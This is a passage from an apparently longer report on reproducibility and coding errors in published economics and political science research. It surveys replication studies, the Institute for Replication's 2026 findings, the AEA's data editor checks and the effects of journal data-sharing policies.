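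Even the visible signs of an error are easy to miss. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, asked 260 people to check the tables and figures of a published heart study for statements that could not both be true. There were 39 such discrepancies. In one table, 18.1% of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. Another table gave a change of −29.3 between two averages that differed by 7.

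The participants missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of participants found none. Half the participants were medical students, and the typical participant spent only 20 minutes on the task, so experienced referees might find more. But those who weren't medical students also typically found none. Cole and colleagues had asked participants to look for contradictions, but many admitted afterwards that they had read for the study's conclusions instead.

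Cole and colleagues already knew about 37 of the discrepancies, and the participants found the other two. A large group can therefore find discrepancies that a careful team has missed, but only if its members have somewhere to report them. The journal that published the heart study knew about the discrepancies and had not told its readers.

### How often economists repeat published work

Few readers of an economics paper redo the analysis. Duvendack, Palmer-Jones and Reed (2017), in *What Is Meant by “Replication” and Why Does It Encounter Resistance*, counted 188 studies in the top 50 economics journals since the late 1960s whose main purpose was to test an earlier published result. The true count may be nearer 234, because the counts for the 16 journals in their breakdown add up to 188, but the percentages add up to only about 80% of the total.

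Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, searched 42 leading journals for what they call policing replications, papers that directly challenge an earlier empirical study and refer to it prominently in their title or abstract. Of the 29,682 papers these journals published between 2010 and 2020, 259 (0.9%) met the definition. The *American Economic Review* and the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* published almost half of them. Very few were in labour, health, development or environmental economics.

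An earlier count for 1974 to 2014 found 130 replications among 126,505 papers, or 0.1%. The two counts differ in period and method, so the higher figure does not prove that replication has become more common. At the *American Economic Review*, comments on earlier articles made up 10–20% of all papers in the 1980s and 1990s, but 2–3% in recent years. Many of the older comments were about theory, and the share of empirical comments fell less steeply.

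All of these figures overstate how often people look for coding errors, because a replication may use new data or a different statistical method without anyone opening the original program.

Before journals put data online, the number of requests authors received was another measure of interest in their data. Hamermesh ran a survey covering 139 empirical papers that two labour economics journals published between 2002 and 2004 with a promise to share the data. Among the authors who answered, 67% at one journal and 54% at the other had never received a request. For the *American Economic Review* the share was only 22%, and the median paper had drawn three requests. But people may want data for reasons other than checking results. More than 20 people had asked for one of Hamermesh's own datasets, and all but one wanted it for teaching.

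### What people gain and lose by checking

A replicator has to obtain the files, work out what someone else's program does and give up time that could go into original research. If the paper is right, there may be nothing to publish. If it is wrong, the replicator may still struggle to find a journal, and colleagues may see the work as derivative or suspect the replicator of malice. Wiebe's comment on Moretti took about three years, which is a long time for a young economist whose job depends on publishing.

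Students such as Thomas Herndon have different incentives because they get course credit for replicating a paper whether or not it is right. Ankel-Peters and colleagues argue that experienced economists should do more replication, so that students are not left to confront powerful authors about possible errors.

Authors have some reason to be careful. Hamermesh notes that a published mistake damages its author's reputation and that ideas have little influence if nobody trusts the evidence. Leading journals also ask for several rounds of revision, so authors need good records to reproduce their own results a year or two later. Hamermesh was angry when the *American Economic Review* first required authors to share their data, because he thought it made empirical work more burdensome than theory, but he later supported the rule.

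Once a paper is published, its author gains little from helping a replicator and may be embarrassed. The chance that anyone will check is also small. Hamermesh suggests that the threat of replication may keep potential cheaters honest even if few people carry it out. That may be true of fraud, because cheaters know what they have done, but the threat is less effective against honest errors, because an author who is sure the code is right sees little reason to fear a check.

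Editors want articles that people will read and cite, and replications attract fewer citations on average than original work. But few editors refuse them outright. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed the editors of the 42 journals, and 79% of the 33 who replied said they would publish replications of papers from their own journal. But only seven of the journals said on their websites that they considered replications or comments.

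Invitations alone have not brought journals many replications. *Labour Economics* invited them when it began in 1993 but stopped after a few years because nobody sent any. The *Journal of Political Economy* ran a section called "Confirmations and Contradictions" from 1977 to 1999, but most of what it printed used new data. To change this, editors would have to reward replication much more generously, for example by publishing careful checks that find no errors.

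Readers may miss even a published correction. As of December 2022, the *American Economic Review*'s web page for an article did not link to comments on it, even those the journal itself had published. According to research cited by Ankel-Peters and colleagues, psychology papers are cited at about the same rate after a failed replication as before it.

### Do the important papers get checked?

An optimist could reply that most papers have too little influence for their errors to do much harm, and that economists will check the few that matter. Hamermesh partly supports this view. Replicators have more to gain from checking a famous paper, and the lack of interest in replication might mean that major errors are rare.

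Some cases support the optimistic view that errors in famous papers get found. In 1974 Martin Feldstein estimated that the US Social Security system greatly reduced private saving. Dean Leimer and Selig Lesnoy later found a programming error in his calculation. Hamermesh says the dispute that followed was probably the profession's best-known over replication in forty years. Errors also came to light in Reinhart and Rogoff's famous paper.

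But researchers rarely check even influential papers directly. Ankel-Peters and colleagues recounted the replications in two earlier reviews of prominent papers, using their own definition. One review covered 70 papers from the *American Economic Review*'s 2010 volume and looked for replications published up to 2016. One paper (1.4%) had received a policing replication, and none had received a "verification", which repeats the original analysis on the same data. The other review covered development economics papers in ten leading journals from 2000 to 2015. Of these, 2.6% had received a policing replication, or 4.4% with working papers included.

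The review of the 70 papers also found that, under its broadest definition, later research had replicated, extended or tested the robustness of 60% of them. But most of this work asked a related question in another setting. If it reached a different answer, the cause could be the country, the period or the method, so nobody would necessarily suspect the code.

Unpublished checks might support the optimist's argument, but they can miss errors too. Students re-analyse well-known papers in courses every year, and most of this work is never published. Some important papers have probably had dozens of such checks. But simply re-running a paper's original program won't expose a coding error, and a student who does find a discrepancy may assume that the mistake is their own.

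Checks also come late, and a correction can't help people who have already relied on the result. Leimer and Lesnoy published their correction in 1982, eight years after Feldstein's paper. The debt paper's errors went undetected for three years while politicians quoted it.

A paper's fame is only part of why people check it. Readers, like authors, look hardest at results that surprise them. When an influential paper confirms what most economists already believe, neither group has much reason to open the code, so its errors are the most likely to go undetected.

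## Studies that re-run and read authors' code

To estimate how often economists' code is wrong, researchers have to examine whole batches of papers, not only those with surprising results. They have done so several times since the 1980s, mostly by re-running the authors' code to check whether it reproduces the published numbers. The share of papers whose results were reproduced ranges from 4% to almost 90%, and much of the difference comes from which papers each study counts.

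### Forty years of re-running papers

*Replication in Empirical Economics* (Dewald, Thursby and Anderson, 1986) was the first large attempt to re-run published empirical work. Dewald edited the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*, and the three economists asked contributors for the data and programs behind its recent and forthcoming papers. Only about a third supplied them. Dewald and colleagues concluded that inadvertent errors in published empirical work were commonplace. The contributors considered many of these errors minor, and only a few changed a qualitative conclusion.

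Some later writers give this project's success rate as 2 of 54 papers, while Chang and Li (2017), in *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, give it as 7 of 54. A stricter rule about what counts as a match might explain the lower figure. On either count, most of the papers failed, even though the 54 include only those for which the team had files and could ask the authors for help.

The same journal later required authors to deposit their data and code in an online archive. McCullough, McGeary and Harrison reported in *Lessons from the JMCB Archive* (2006) that most authors had not. By Chang and Li's tally, the archive should have contained files for 186 papers that used public data and software McCullough's team could run. It had files for 62, and the team reproduced 14 without asking the authors for help.

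Chang and Li chose 67 papers with a key result about US GDP, published in 13 well-regarded journals between July 2008 and October 2013. They wanted an upper limit on the success rate, so they used a very loose rule. For example, if a paper estimated that a dollar of government spending raises GDP by $2, any replicated figure above $1 counted as a success.

Chang and Li reproduced the results of 22 papers using only the posted files and instructions, and seven more with the authors' help. Of the 38 failures, 21 lacked some of the data or code, six relied entirely on confidential data, and two needed software that Chang and Li did not have. In the other nine, everything seemed to be there, but the program crashed or gave a qualitatively different answer. A few programs seemed to be running normally until Chang and Li discovered, weeks later, that the code was stuck in an infinite loop.

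After releasing their first results, Chang and Li noticed that they had wrongly marked one paper's files as incomplete. A second round of emails then produced the missing code for another paper. In some later calculations they count both papers as successes. That would make 31 successes among the 59 papers with public data and available software, or just over half. Their headline conclusion is based on 29 of 59, or just under half.

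In *The Reproducibility of Economics Research*, Herbert, Kingi and colleagues (2021) had undergraduates who knew Stata and Matlab try to reproduce articles from the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics*, which requires authors to post their data. The students worked between 2014 and 2018. They could not contact the authors, and they had to record every change they made to the code. Of 162 articles without confidential data, they reproduced 68 fully and another 69 partly. Some of the successful reproductions needed complex changes to the code. The students had limited time and training, so a more experienced checker might have reproduced some of the rest.

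These two studies also differ on whether influential papers are easier to reproduce. Chang and Li found that a paper with 2.7 times as many citations was about ten percentage points more likely to be reproducible, while Herbert and colleagues found that reproducible articles were cited no more than others. The papers Chang and Li tested came from 13 journals with different rules on sharing, so the link may partly reflect differences between journals.

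Pérignon and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Reproducibility in Finance*, examined more than 1,000 answers that 168 research teams had given to the same six questions, using the same raw data. Checkers reproduced the answers exactly 52% of the time, and counted anything less than an exact match as a failure. They had the teams' code, so missing files cannot explain the failures. Teams with better coding skills and simpler code did better, and teams tended to overestimate how reproducible their own work was.

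Political scientists found similar problems when a journal re-ran papers' code before publication. Eubank reports in *Lessons from a Decade of Replications* (2016) that the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science* had reviewed the replication packages of 24 empirical papers since September 2012, and only four needed no changes. In 14 of the papers, some results differed from those the authors' own code produced.

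The broadest study, by Miske and colleagues, assessed 145 of the 600 papers in a random sample from the social and behavioural sciences. They had the original authors' data for most of these and rebuilt the dataset from the original sources for the others. They counted a result as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched, and as approximately reproduced if every statistic came within 15% of the published one and any *p*-value within 0.05. A result could therefore lose its statistical significance and still count as approximately reproduced. For example, if the ratio of a coefficient to its standard error falls from 2.17 to 1.85, the *p*-value rises from .03 to about .06.

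Some papers had several claims, so Miske and colleagues counted a paper with three reproducible claims out of four as 0.75 of a paper. By this method, 76.3 papers reproduced precisely and 104.5 at least approximately. The rates depended on what the checkers had to work with. With the authors' data and code, 75% of papers reproduced precisely and 88% at least approximately. With the data alone, the rates were 43% and 73%. When the checkers had to rebuild the dataset and write new code, the rates were 11% and 38%.

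### How the denominator changes the rate

The table shows how the rates change when researchers leave out papers they could not check. The figures for Chang and Li include papers that needed the authors' help.

| Study | Papers counted | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dewald and colleagues | Files available | 7 of 54 (or 2 of 54) | 13% (or 4%) |
| McCullough and colleagues | Public data, available software | 14 of 186 | 8% |
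| | Files also in the archive | 14 of 62 | 23% |
| Chang and Li | All | 29 of 67 | 43% |
| | Public data, available software | 29 of 59 | 49% |
| | Files also complete | 29 of 38 | 76% |
| Herbert and colleagues | All articles assessed | – | 25% |
| | No confidential data | 68 of 162 | 42% |
| | No confidential data, partial successes included | 137 of 162 | 85% |
| Miske and colleagues | All sampled | 104.5 of 600 | 17% |
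| | Assessed | 104.5 of 145 | 72% |
| | Assessed with authors' data and code | 73.3 of 83.2 | 88% |

Miske and colleagues' 17% is the better estimate of how many published results an outsider can verify, because a paper without data can't be verified, whatever its quality. Their 72% is closer to the share of papers that report their results accurately, but only if the papers without data resemble the others. The true share would be 93% if all 455 unassessed papers would have reproduced and 17% if none would have, and the sample doesn't show where in that range it lies.

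Miske and colleagues sampled 102 economics papers and assessed 33 of them. They reproduced about 24, which is 72% of the papers they assessed and 23% of those they sampled.

Comparisons over time also need matching denominators, so Chang and Li calculated their rates using those of the earlier studies. Without help from authors, they reproduced 37% of papers with public data and available software, compared with 8% for McCullough and colleagues. Among papers with files, the rates were 58% and 23%. Reproducibility had probably improved, although part of the gap comes from Chang and Li's looser rule.

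None of these rates measures how often code contains errors, because counting errors requires someone to read the programs. The most common reason for failure in Chang and Li's study was a missing file, and a paper with an incomplete archive may still have correct calculations.

### The replication games

The Institute for Replication, led by the economist Abel Brodeur at the University of Ottawa, has organised the largest effort of this kind. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports on the first 110 papers it examined, 79 in economics and 31 in political science. The papers were published in twelve leading journals in 2022 and 2023.

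Teams checked 83 of the papers through "replication games", one-day events for researchers and graduate students. The organisers offer each team a list of about five papers in its subfield about three weeks before the event. The team, usually three to five people, picks one and studies the package before the event. Members of the institute's board found reproducers for the other 27 papers.

One day was rarely enough for the teams, which spent 13 days on a paper on average. About 8% of them spent more than 100 days, typically because they had found major errors and had to discuss them repeatedly with the authors. About half of the reproducers were graduate students. By late 2025 the institute had held 80 games with more than 3,500 participants.

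The institute tells teams to test whether a result holds up and warns them against trying to overturn it. Only 3.6% of teams said they chose their paper because they doubted its main results. The sample is therefore much better for estimating error rates than the famous cases of coding errors. It is still not random, because it contains too many papers with public data and about a quarter of the teams considered how long the results would take to reproduce. If those teams preferred papers that were quick to reproduce, they probably avoided the longest and most complicated programs, where errors should be most common.

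Each team scored its paper for computational reproducibility on a ten-point scale. A paper passed if the code produced the published numbers from the raw data, or from the cleaned data when the authors had not supplied the raw data. Teams could correct file paths and install missing software without failing the paper. They tested only the claims they chose to investigate. More than 85% of the papers passed. In the rest, some data or code was missing, the code did not run, or the results did not match.

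This rate is much higher than in most of the earlier studies, but the institute's task was easier. Nearly every paper had a package with cleaned data, which makes the sample comparable to the 83.2 papers for which Miske and colleagues had data and code, and the two rates are similar. All but 18 of the 110 papers also came from journals that run authors' code before publication.

### What the teams found in the code

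The teams found coding errors in 26 of the 110 papers (24%, which the article rounds to about 25%). They counted only errors that could have affected a paper's claims and ignored trivial problems such as missing software packages. With a sample this small, the figure could vary by chance from about 16% to 33%.

Errors in control variables were the most common, affecting ten papers. Eight papers had errors in the sample of observations they analyzed. The main explanatory variable was wrong in five papers and the outcome variable in four. Two papers had errors in estimation, two had errors in calculating statistical uncertainty, and five had errors of other kinds. These numbers add up to more than 26 because some papers had several errors. Another 13 papers had small discrepancies between the code's output and the printed numbers, mostly from rounding, and none of these affected a conclusion.

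Teams found errors in 26% of the economics papers and 16% of the political science papers. The article suggests that economists write longer programs, which would give them more chances to make a mistake. That is plausible, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, since only 31 papers were in political science.

The article singles out several major errors, including these:

- *Duplicated observations.* One dataset contained a very large number of duplicate rows. As in the grant study, extra copies can make an estimate look more precise than it is.
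- *A mislabelled treatment.* The variable that recorded who had received the treatment was wrong for many or all of the observations. In the grant study, this would mean marking firms that got grants as firms that did not.
- *An incomplete comparison.* A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. One such analysis left out some of the terms it needed.
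- *A different model.* The program used a different model or estimation method from the one the article described.

The incomplete comparison is the least obvious of these. Suppose the economist wants to know whether grants raise wages more at small firms than at large ones. The regression needs a term for that extra effect, but also terms for simpler differences, such as whether wages at all small firms rose faster that year. If wages at small firms rose by $10 for an unrelated reason and the regression has no term for it, the regression can attribute part of the $10 to the grants. The program still runs normally, and the table shows a coefficient with the right label.

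The article reports the errors in broad categories, so readers cannot tell how they arose. A control variable might be wrong because of a bad merge, an unconverted missing-value code or a typing mistake. Anyone who wanted to know which habits cause the most trouble would have to read the teams' individual reports.

### Recoding and random numbers

Some teams also rewrote the analysis, either in different software or without looking at the authors' program. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports 23 such exercises. Ten gave identical results, ten showed minor numerical differences, and three showed major differences that affected at least one claim. The detailed breakdown in the supplement adds up to 24, because it lists 11 identical results instead of ten.

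Three in 23 is 13%, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 34%. The exercises were also weaker tests than recoding can be, because in 17 of them the team read the authors' program while translating it into another language. A translator who follows the original line by line may reproduce a conceptual mistake, such as merging on the wrong variable. Only seven exercises were done blind, and one of those found a major difference.

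Two correct programs can produce slightly different results because statistical packages round differently, use different default settings and generate random numbers in different ways. This makes it harder to decide whether a small discrepancy deserves investigation.

One team ran a paper's R program without recoding it, but in a different version of R from the one the authors had used. About half of the paper's main claims no longer held, because the estimates lost statistical significance or changed sign. The team traced the problem to R 3.6.0, which had changed the default method for generating random numbers. Of the 110 papers, this was the only one in which a different software version had such a large effect.

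The authors had not necessarily made a coding error. When R changed its method for drawing random numbers, the same fixed starting point, called a seed, began to produce different numbers. A reliable result should barely change when that happens. If half of the claims depend on which numbers the computer draws, the published estimates were partly due to chance. A checker using the original version of R would have reproduced them exactly and missed the problem, but running the analysis with 20 different seeds would have exposed it.

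### Reproducible and wrong

More than 85% of papers could be reproduced even though about a quarter contained coding errors, because re-running a program repeats its mistakes. *Reinforcing Reproducibility and Replicability* (2023), the introduction to an issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review*, warns that replication packages "may be reproducible, but wrong".

The institute's figures imply that at least 9% of its papers reproduced despite containing a coding error. Coding errors appeared in 24% of papers, and 85% of papers reproduced. Even if all of the 15% that failed to reproduce had contained errors, another 9% with errors must have reproduced. If errors were equally common among papers that passed and papers that failed, about 20% of all papers would have reproduced despite containing an error.

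Failed reproductions therefore reveal only some kinds of error, such as a miscopied number or a program that the authors changed after making their tables.

### Why a quarter is probably too low

The institute's researchers believe that 25% understates the share of papers with errors. Reproducers may have missed some errors, and many packages lacked files that could contain others. The share of packages with both the raw data and the cleaning code is about 30% in the article's main text, but about 45% in its methods section, plus 13.5% with part of the cleaning code. By either count, most teams could not check the whole path from raw data to published table. The errors in Moretti's patent study and the housing study with the misspelt cities both arose while the data were being prepared.

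The effect of missed errors could be large. If the teams noticed a problem in 80% of the papers that had one, the true share would be about 30%. In Johnson and Tjahjono's inspection experiment, groups of three found 44% of the errors in a program. If the teams noticed a problem in 44% of the papers that had one, the true share would be 54%. That figure may be too high, because a paper with several errors gives a team several chances to find one. It could also be too low, because the teams in the games had robustness checks to run and a report to write, and were not reading every line.

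The reproducers' skill probably matters as well. Six groups of analysts independently studied what predicted whether a paper's results survived re-analysis. In most of their estimates, reproducers with more coding experience tended to find results less robust, and no estimate was statistically significant in the other direction. The analysts did not test whether experienced reproducers also found more coding errors, but they probably did.

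Error rates in software also make it hard to believe that three-quarters of economics papers have flawless code. Even at the lower of the two rates for well-tested commercial software, a 3,000-line program has a 95% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. This doesn't contradict the institute's figure, because the institute counted only errors that could matter, and most of the errors in such a program might never affect a published number.

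False alarms could push the estimate the other way, since a reproducer may mistake an unusual choice for an error, but they seem to have been rare. The institute sends each report to the paper's authors before releasing it, and in the end no authors disputed that the errors existed. The estimate applies only to leading journals that require authors to share their files. Nobody has made a comparable count for journals without that rule, where authors know that outsiders are unlikely to see their code.

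### How much the errors matter

The project's most widely quoted result comes from robustness tests, in which the teams changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, such as adding control variables or dropping unusual observations. Of 2,695 estimates that were originally significant at the 5% level, 72% remained significant and kept the same sign. The median estimate was 99% of its original size.

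According to the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, the researchers excluded coding errors from the re-analyses, so the 72% shows how often a result survived a different choice of method. These figures do not measure the effect of bugs, and it would be wrong to conclude that bugs overturned the other 28% or, from the 99%, that bugs hardly affect the size of estimates.

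Among the originally significant estimates, 78% remained significant when the teams changed the control variables, 64% when they changed the sample, and 45% when they measured the outcome differently, though the last figure is based on only 96 estimates. Among results that were not significant originally, 89% remained so.

Many estimates lost their significance even though the median hardly changed, partly because individual estimates moved a lot in both directions. About 69% of the re-analysed estimates were between half and double their original size, 16% were at least twice as large, 9% were half the size or smaller, and 6% changed sign. Another reason is that many published results lie only just above the threshold for significance. An estimate that is 2.0 times its standard error needs to fall by only about 2% relative to that error to lose significance. The published results bunch just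 above the threshold and the re-analysed ones don't. According to the article, this is strong evidence that significant results are more likely to be published.

Teams also chose which checks to run, and those with a written plan almost always departed from it after seeing the package. A team hoping for a dramatic finding could have favoured checks that weakened the result. The institute discouraged this, and authors could object to unreasonable checks, but the 72% still depends on the teams' judgement, and other reasonable checks might have given a noticeably higher or lower figure.

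There is much less evidence on the effects of the coding errors. The article states that not all of them changed a paper's conclusions and that several were major, but it does not report how many conclusions failed after the code was corrected. "Several" among 110 papers suggests that at least a few percent had a serious error. This mix of major and harmless errors would fit the 1986 project and Powell and colleagues' spreadsheet audit, where many of the errors changed little or nothing.

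About 95% of authors responded when the institute contacted them, and 30% of those sent a formal reply. Some disagreement remained for 23% of the papers, mostly about whether a re-analysis was valid. Authors accepted that the coding errors were real but sometimes disputed their importance. An author would like the error to be trivial, and a reproducer may get more attention if it isn't. The best way to settle how much an error matters is to correct only that error and publish the results before and after. Wiebe's comment on Moretti did this for some of the errors, including the one in the citation formula.

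### Several teams, one dataset

Two experiments by Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues show that results can depend heavily on how the raw data are cleaned, even when competent researchers do the cleaning.

*The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics* (2021) describes an experiment in which seven economists independently repeated each of two published studies, starting from the same raw data and research question. No two economists working on the same study ended up with the same number of observations. For one of the studies, they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The estimates varied between economists by three to four times as much as the typical standard error would suggest. Standard errors don't include the variation that comes from different people analyzing the same data, and a reader of one published paper sees only one of the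 possible analyses.

Many of the decisions behind these differences would probably never have appeared in a published article. An economist may drop people with missing incomes, or decide that someone who worked 35 hours counts as full-time, without considering either choice worth reporting.

*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025) used 146 teams to separate the effect of data preparation from that of research design. In each of three rounds, every team estimated the effect of the same US immigration policy on employment. The teams had few instructions in the first round and a prescribed research design in the second. In the third, they also received data that the organisers had cleaned. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points in the first round, 4.0 in the second and 2.4 in the third.

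The increase in the second round was unexpected because the teams had less freedom than before. Huntington-Klein and colleagues attributed it largely to teams that did not follow the prescribed design exactly. Some of the variation was therefore error in the strict sense that these teams' programs did not do what the instructions described. Once all the teams had the same cleaned data, the differences in sample size almost disappeared and the estimates moved closer together.

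These experiments help explain why Miske and colleagues had so much less success when they had to rebuild a dataset. A checker who starts from the original sources has to make dozens of small decisions that the authors may never have written down. If the result differs, either the authors or the checker may have made a mistake, or both may have prepared the data sensibly in different ways. The checker needs the authors' cleaning code to find out which happened.

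## Data and code rules at journals and what they changed

The American Economic Association (AEA), which publishes the *American Economic Review*, did not require authors to submit their data-cleaning code until 2019. Economics journals had been asking for data and programs since the 1980s, but for most of that time very few ran the programs, and some did not notice when authors failed to send the files.

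### Files that nobody checked

The *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking* was one of the first economics journals with a data policy. Fišar, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Reproducibility in Management Science* that only eight of the first 54 papers under the policy came with enough material to attempt a reproduction. The journal later told authors to deposit their files in an online archive, but most did not.

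The *American Economic Review* announced its own rule in 2004, when Ben Bernanke was editor. Members of the American Economic Association had asked for it, according to *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification* (2022), a paper on training students to check replication packages. Under the policy in force from 2005 to 2019, authors emailed their files to the publications office after the journal accepted their paper. The association asked for the dataset and programs behind the final results, with a description of how the authors had built the dataset. Authors could leave out the earlier files and programs, such as the merge in the grant study, if they agreed to help any replicator who asked for them.

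The rule put more files online, but many archives were incomplete. Fišar and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Glandon of 39 articles that the *American Economic Review* published between 2006 and 2008. Only 20 had a complete archive, and eight could not be reproduced without contacting the authors.

The rule may also have exempted the Papers and Proceedings issue, where Reinhart and Rogoff's disputed article on public debt appeared. INET, an economics research institute, says it did, which supports Rogoff's account of how the journal treated these papers. Papers in that issue now come under the same policy as other articles, although the data editor gives them only a cursory review.

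### Checks before acceptance

The AEA appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University, in January 2018. In July 2019 it adopted a policy requiring data and code files before acceptance instead of after it. This gave the association more leverage, because authors whose paper is already accepted have little reason to hurry to supply a missing file. The AEA (2019) also told its members that the data editor's team would run the code where feasible.

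| | 2005 policy | 2019 policy | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files due | After acceptance | Before acceptance | Before acceptance |
| Cleaning code | Optional | Required | Required, even if the raw data are confidential |
| Raw data | Required only for experiments | Required if the authors may share them | Required, unless confidential or already in a trusted archive |
| Data the authors cannot share | Exemption on request | Authors explain how others can get access | Authors must also keep the files for at least five years and help replicators |
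| Check | None specified | By the data editor | By the data editor |

The AEA revised the policy in September 2020, February 2024 and February 2026. The current *Data and Code Availability Policy* rules out most offers to share data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets them. Such requests can go unanswered, as Baker's request about the debt paper did.

The package must include a README that explains which program produces each table, how long the programs take to run, and how much money and time an outsider would need to obtain the data. In rare cases the editors can relax the rules for data that authors cannot share, but the article must then disclose the exception in its acknowledgements.

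In the *DCAS v1.0 Compliance Self-Assessment* (2023), which compares the AEA's policy with a standard that several economics journals share, the AEA Data Editor admits that the rule on describing every variable is "somewhat difficult to enforce". Without a description, a reader may not know, for example, that −999 means no answer.

### How the replication lab checks a package

At most AEA journals, the check begins when an editor conditionally accepts a paper. The authors upload their package to an online repository and send the editorial office the manuscript and a form describing the package. The office passes the paper to the LDI Replication Lab, which Vilhuber runs at Cornell. The lab's *AEA Jira workflow* describes the next steps.

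A supervisor assigns the package to a student, considering what software the student knows, how complicated the package is and how urgent the case is (an author may soon be up for tenure, for example). Before running anything, the student writes a preliminary report on whether the README is clear enough, whether the lab can get all the data, and whether it has the software and computing power to run the code.

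The lab also checks that the authors cite their data and have the right to publish them, and looks for obvious personal information. The LDI Replication Lab's *Background* mentions authors who provided data after first refusing, and data that the lab rejected because the licence did not allow distribution.

Then the student runs the code, which almost always needs some debugging. If it needs too much, the lab returns the package and explains what failed. If the code finishes, the student compares its tables and figures with those in the manuscript. The lab expects them to match to the last decimal place, unless the README explains why they won't.

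The data editor's report goes back to the authors with one of four decisions:

- *Accept.* The authors don't need to change anything.
- *Accept with changes.* The manuscript or package needs minor corrections, and nobody has to run the code again.
- *Conditional accept.* The changes are substantial enough for the data editor to review the package again.
- *Revise and resubmit.* The lab has found something that casts doubt on the results, so the journal's editor or referees may need to look at the paper again.

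After a conditional acceptance, the authors correct and resubmit the package until the data editor is satisfied. The LDI Replication Lab tells students that they will probably have to re-run the code if the first report required changes to the programs or found mismatched results. They usually don't have to if the report asked only for data citations or a better README.

The lab very rarely asks authors to revise and resubmit a paper, and by 2024 no such case had ended in rejection. This could mean that authors can nearly always fix what the lab finds, or that the lab seldom finds the most serious errors because it isn't looking for them.

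By 2026 the lab had received about 2,800 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports, or 1.6 per manuscript, according to the AEA Data Editor. Most papers go through no more than two rounds. Undergraduates do almost all the checks. The lab recruits a new group every four months, mostly from Cornell, and trains them for about 20 hours. Not all of them are economics students. So far, 201 undergraduates have taken part, along with seven graduate students and three recent graduates working as research assistants.

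### Sharing before and after the rules

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* includes a count of replication packages at the project's twelve journals. Among the 1,150 papers that should have had a package under the AEA's 2020 definition, the share with one rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor during this period, much of the increase came within a year of the appointment.

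Political science accounts for much of the overall rise. The share of its papers with a package rose from 23% in 2014 to 67% in 2017, while the share in economics rose from 73% to 85%. Most papers in these economics journals therefore had a package before the AEA appointed its data editor. This left the 2019 policy more scope to improve the contents of packages than to increase their number, and the supplement to *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* reports that READMEs and cleaning code became more common.

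The supplement also compares journals with and without a data editor in 2023. Packages at journals with a data editor were about 26 percentage points more likely to contain complete cleaning code and about 19 points more likely to contain the raw data. But the comparison seems to use the whole sample, which goes back to 2014, when the AEA's journals did not yet have a data editor, so some of the difference may reflect other features of these journals.

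*Management Science*, a leading business journal, only encouraged authors to share their data until June 2019, when it made sharing compulsory for new submissions. Volunteer editors check that each replication package is complete but don't try to reproduce the results. Fišar and colleagues recruited 733 researchers to try to reproduce them.

The researchers compared articles under the new rule with 334 that the journal had accepted shortly before the change and that the rule would have covered. Only 42 of the 334 had a package, and the researchers could at least largely reproduce 55% of those, or about 7% of the 334. Under the new rule, they could at least largely reproduce 68% of articles, and 95% of those for which they could get the data and had the necessary software and hardware.

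Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, sampled eight papers per year from each of three leading political science journals, 384 in all, published between 2010 and 2025. They had an AI system download and run the replication packages. A paper counted as fully reproducible if every coefficient in its main regression tables matched. The study divides "before" from "after" at 2016 for the *American Political Science Review* and at 2015 for the other two journals, roughly when they put a joint commitment to open data into practice.

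| Journal | Files compulsory from | Results checked from | Reproducible before | Reproducible after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *American Journal of Political Science* | 2012 | 2015 | 47.0% | 84.4% |
| *Journal of Politics* | 2015 | 2021 | 20.6% | 81.2% |
| *American Political Science Review* | 2016 | About 2021 | 16.9% | 73.0% |
| **All three** | | | **29.6%** | **79.8%** |

Of the 147 papers that were not fully reproducible, 109 had no package and 24 relied on data that outsiders could not get. When the data were accessible and the code could be run, 237 of 251 papers (94.4%) reproduced fully.

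### Rules that nobody enforces

Many journals have a data or code policy but no way of enforcing it. Fišar and colleagues cite a survey of 327 economics journals in which 59% had a data policy, up from 21% in 2014. They also looked at the 24 journals that the University of Texas at Dallas uses to rank business schools. Twenty had a policy on data or code, ten of those required sharing, and only two had an editor to enforce it.

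The *Journal of Development Economics* requires authors to share their data. Brodeur examined 75 articles it published in 2022 and found that 47 had no replication package or offered the files only on request. Another 13 relied on confidential data, 14 linked to a package, and one provided only code and instructions for getting the data. Fewer than a quarter of the articles that didn't rely on confidential data had complied in full.

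When Brodeur wrote to the 47 articles' authors, seven supplied a package. Some had not known that the policy existed. A few said that they had sent their files to the journal and were surprised to learn that it had not posted them. The journal was therefore partly at fault, and a stricter policy would not have helped unless someone was assigned to check the website.

### Did the rules cause the improvement?

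Sharing data and code might have become more common without the rules. Free online archives made it easier, younger economists learned to expect it, and editors may have adopted rules once most of their authors were ready for them. No journal has assigned its rule to papers at random, so all the evidence comes from comparing periods or journals.

A gradual change in habits does not easily explain the rapid increase in sharing at *Management Science*. About an eighth of the comparison articles, accepted between January 2018 and April 2019, had a package. Nearly all articles had one under the rule, which applied to papers submitted from June 2019. If economists had simply become used to sharing, most authors in the *Journal of Development Economics* would also have shared their packages in 2022, as authors in the leading journals did. The rules probably caused much of the increase in sharing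 where somebody enforced them.

Xu and Yang also argue that running the code before publication, not merely requiring authors to deposit it, drove the improvement in political science, although elsewhere in the paper they say only that these checks are associated with the improvement. Their evidence for this claim is weaker. The *Journal of Politics* did not check results until 2021, yet its reproducibility rate since 2015 is almost the same as that of the *American Journal of Political Science*, which checked results throughout that period. The *American Political Science Review* lags behind, but with about 80 papers per journal, the gap could be due to chance.

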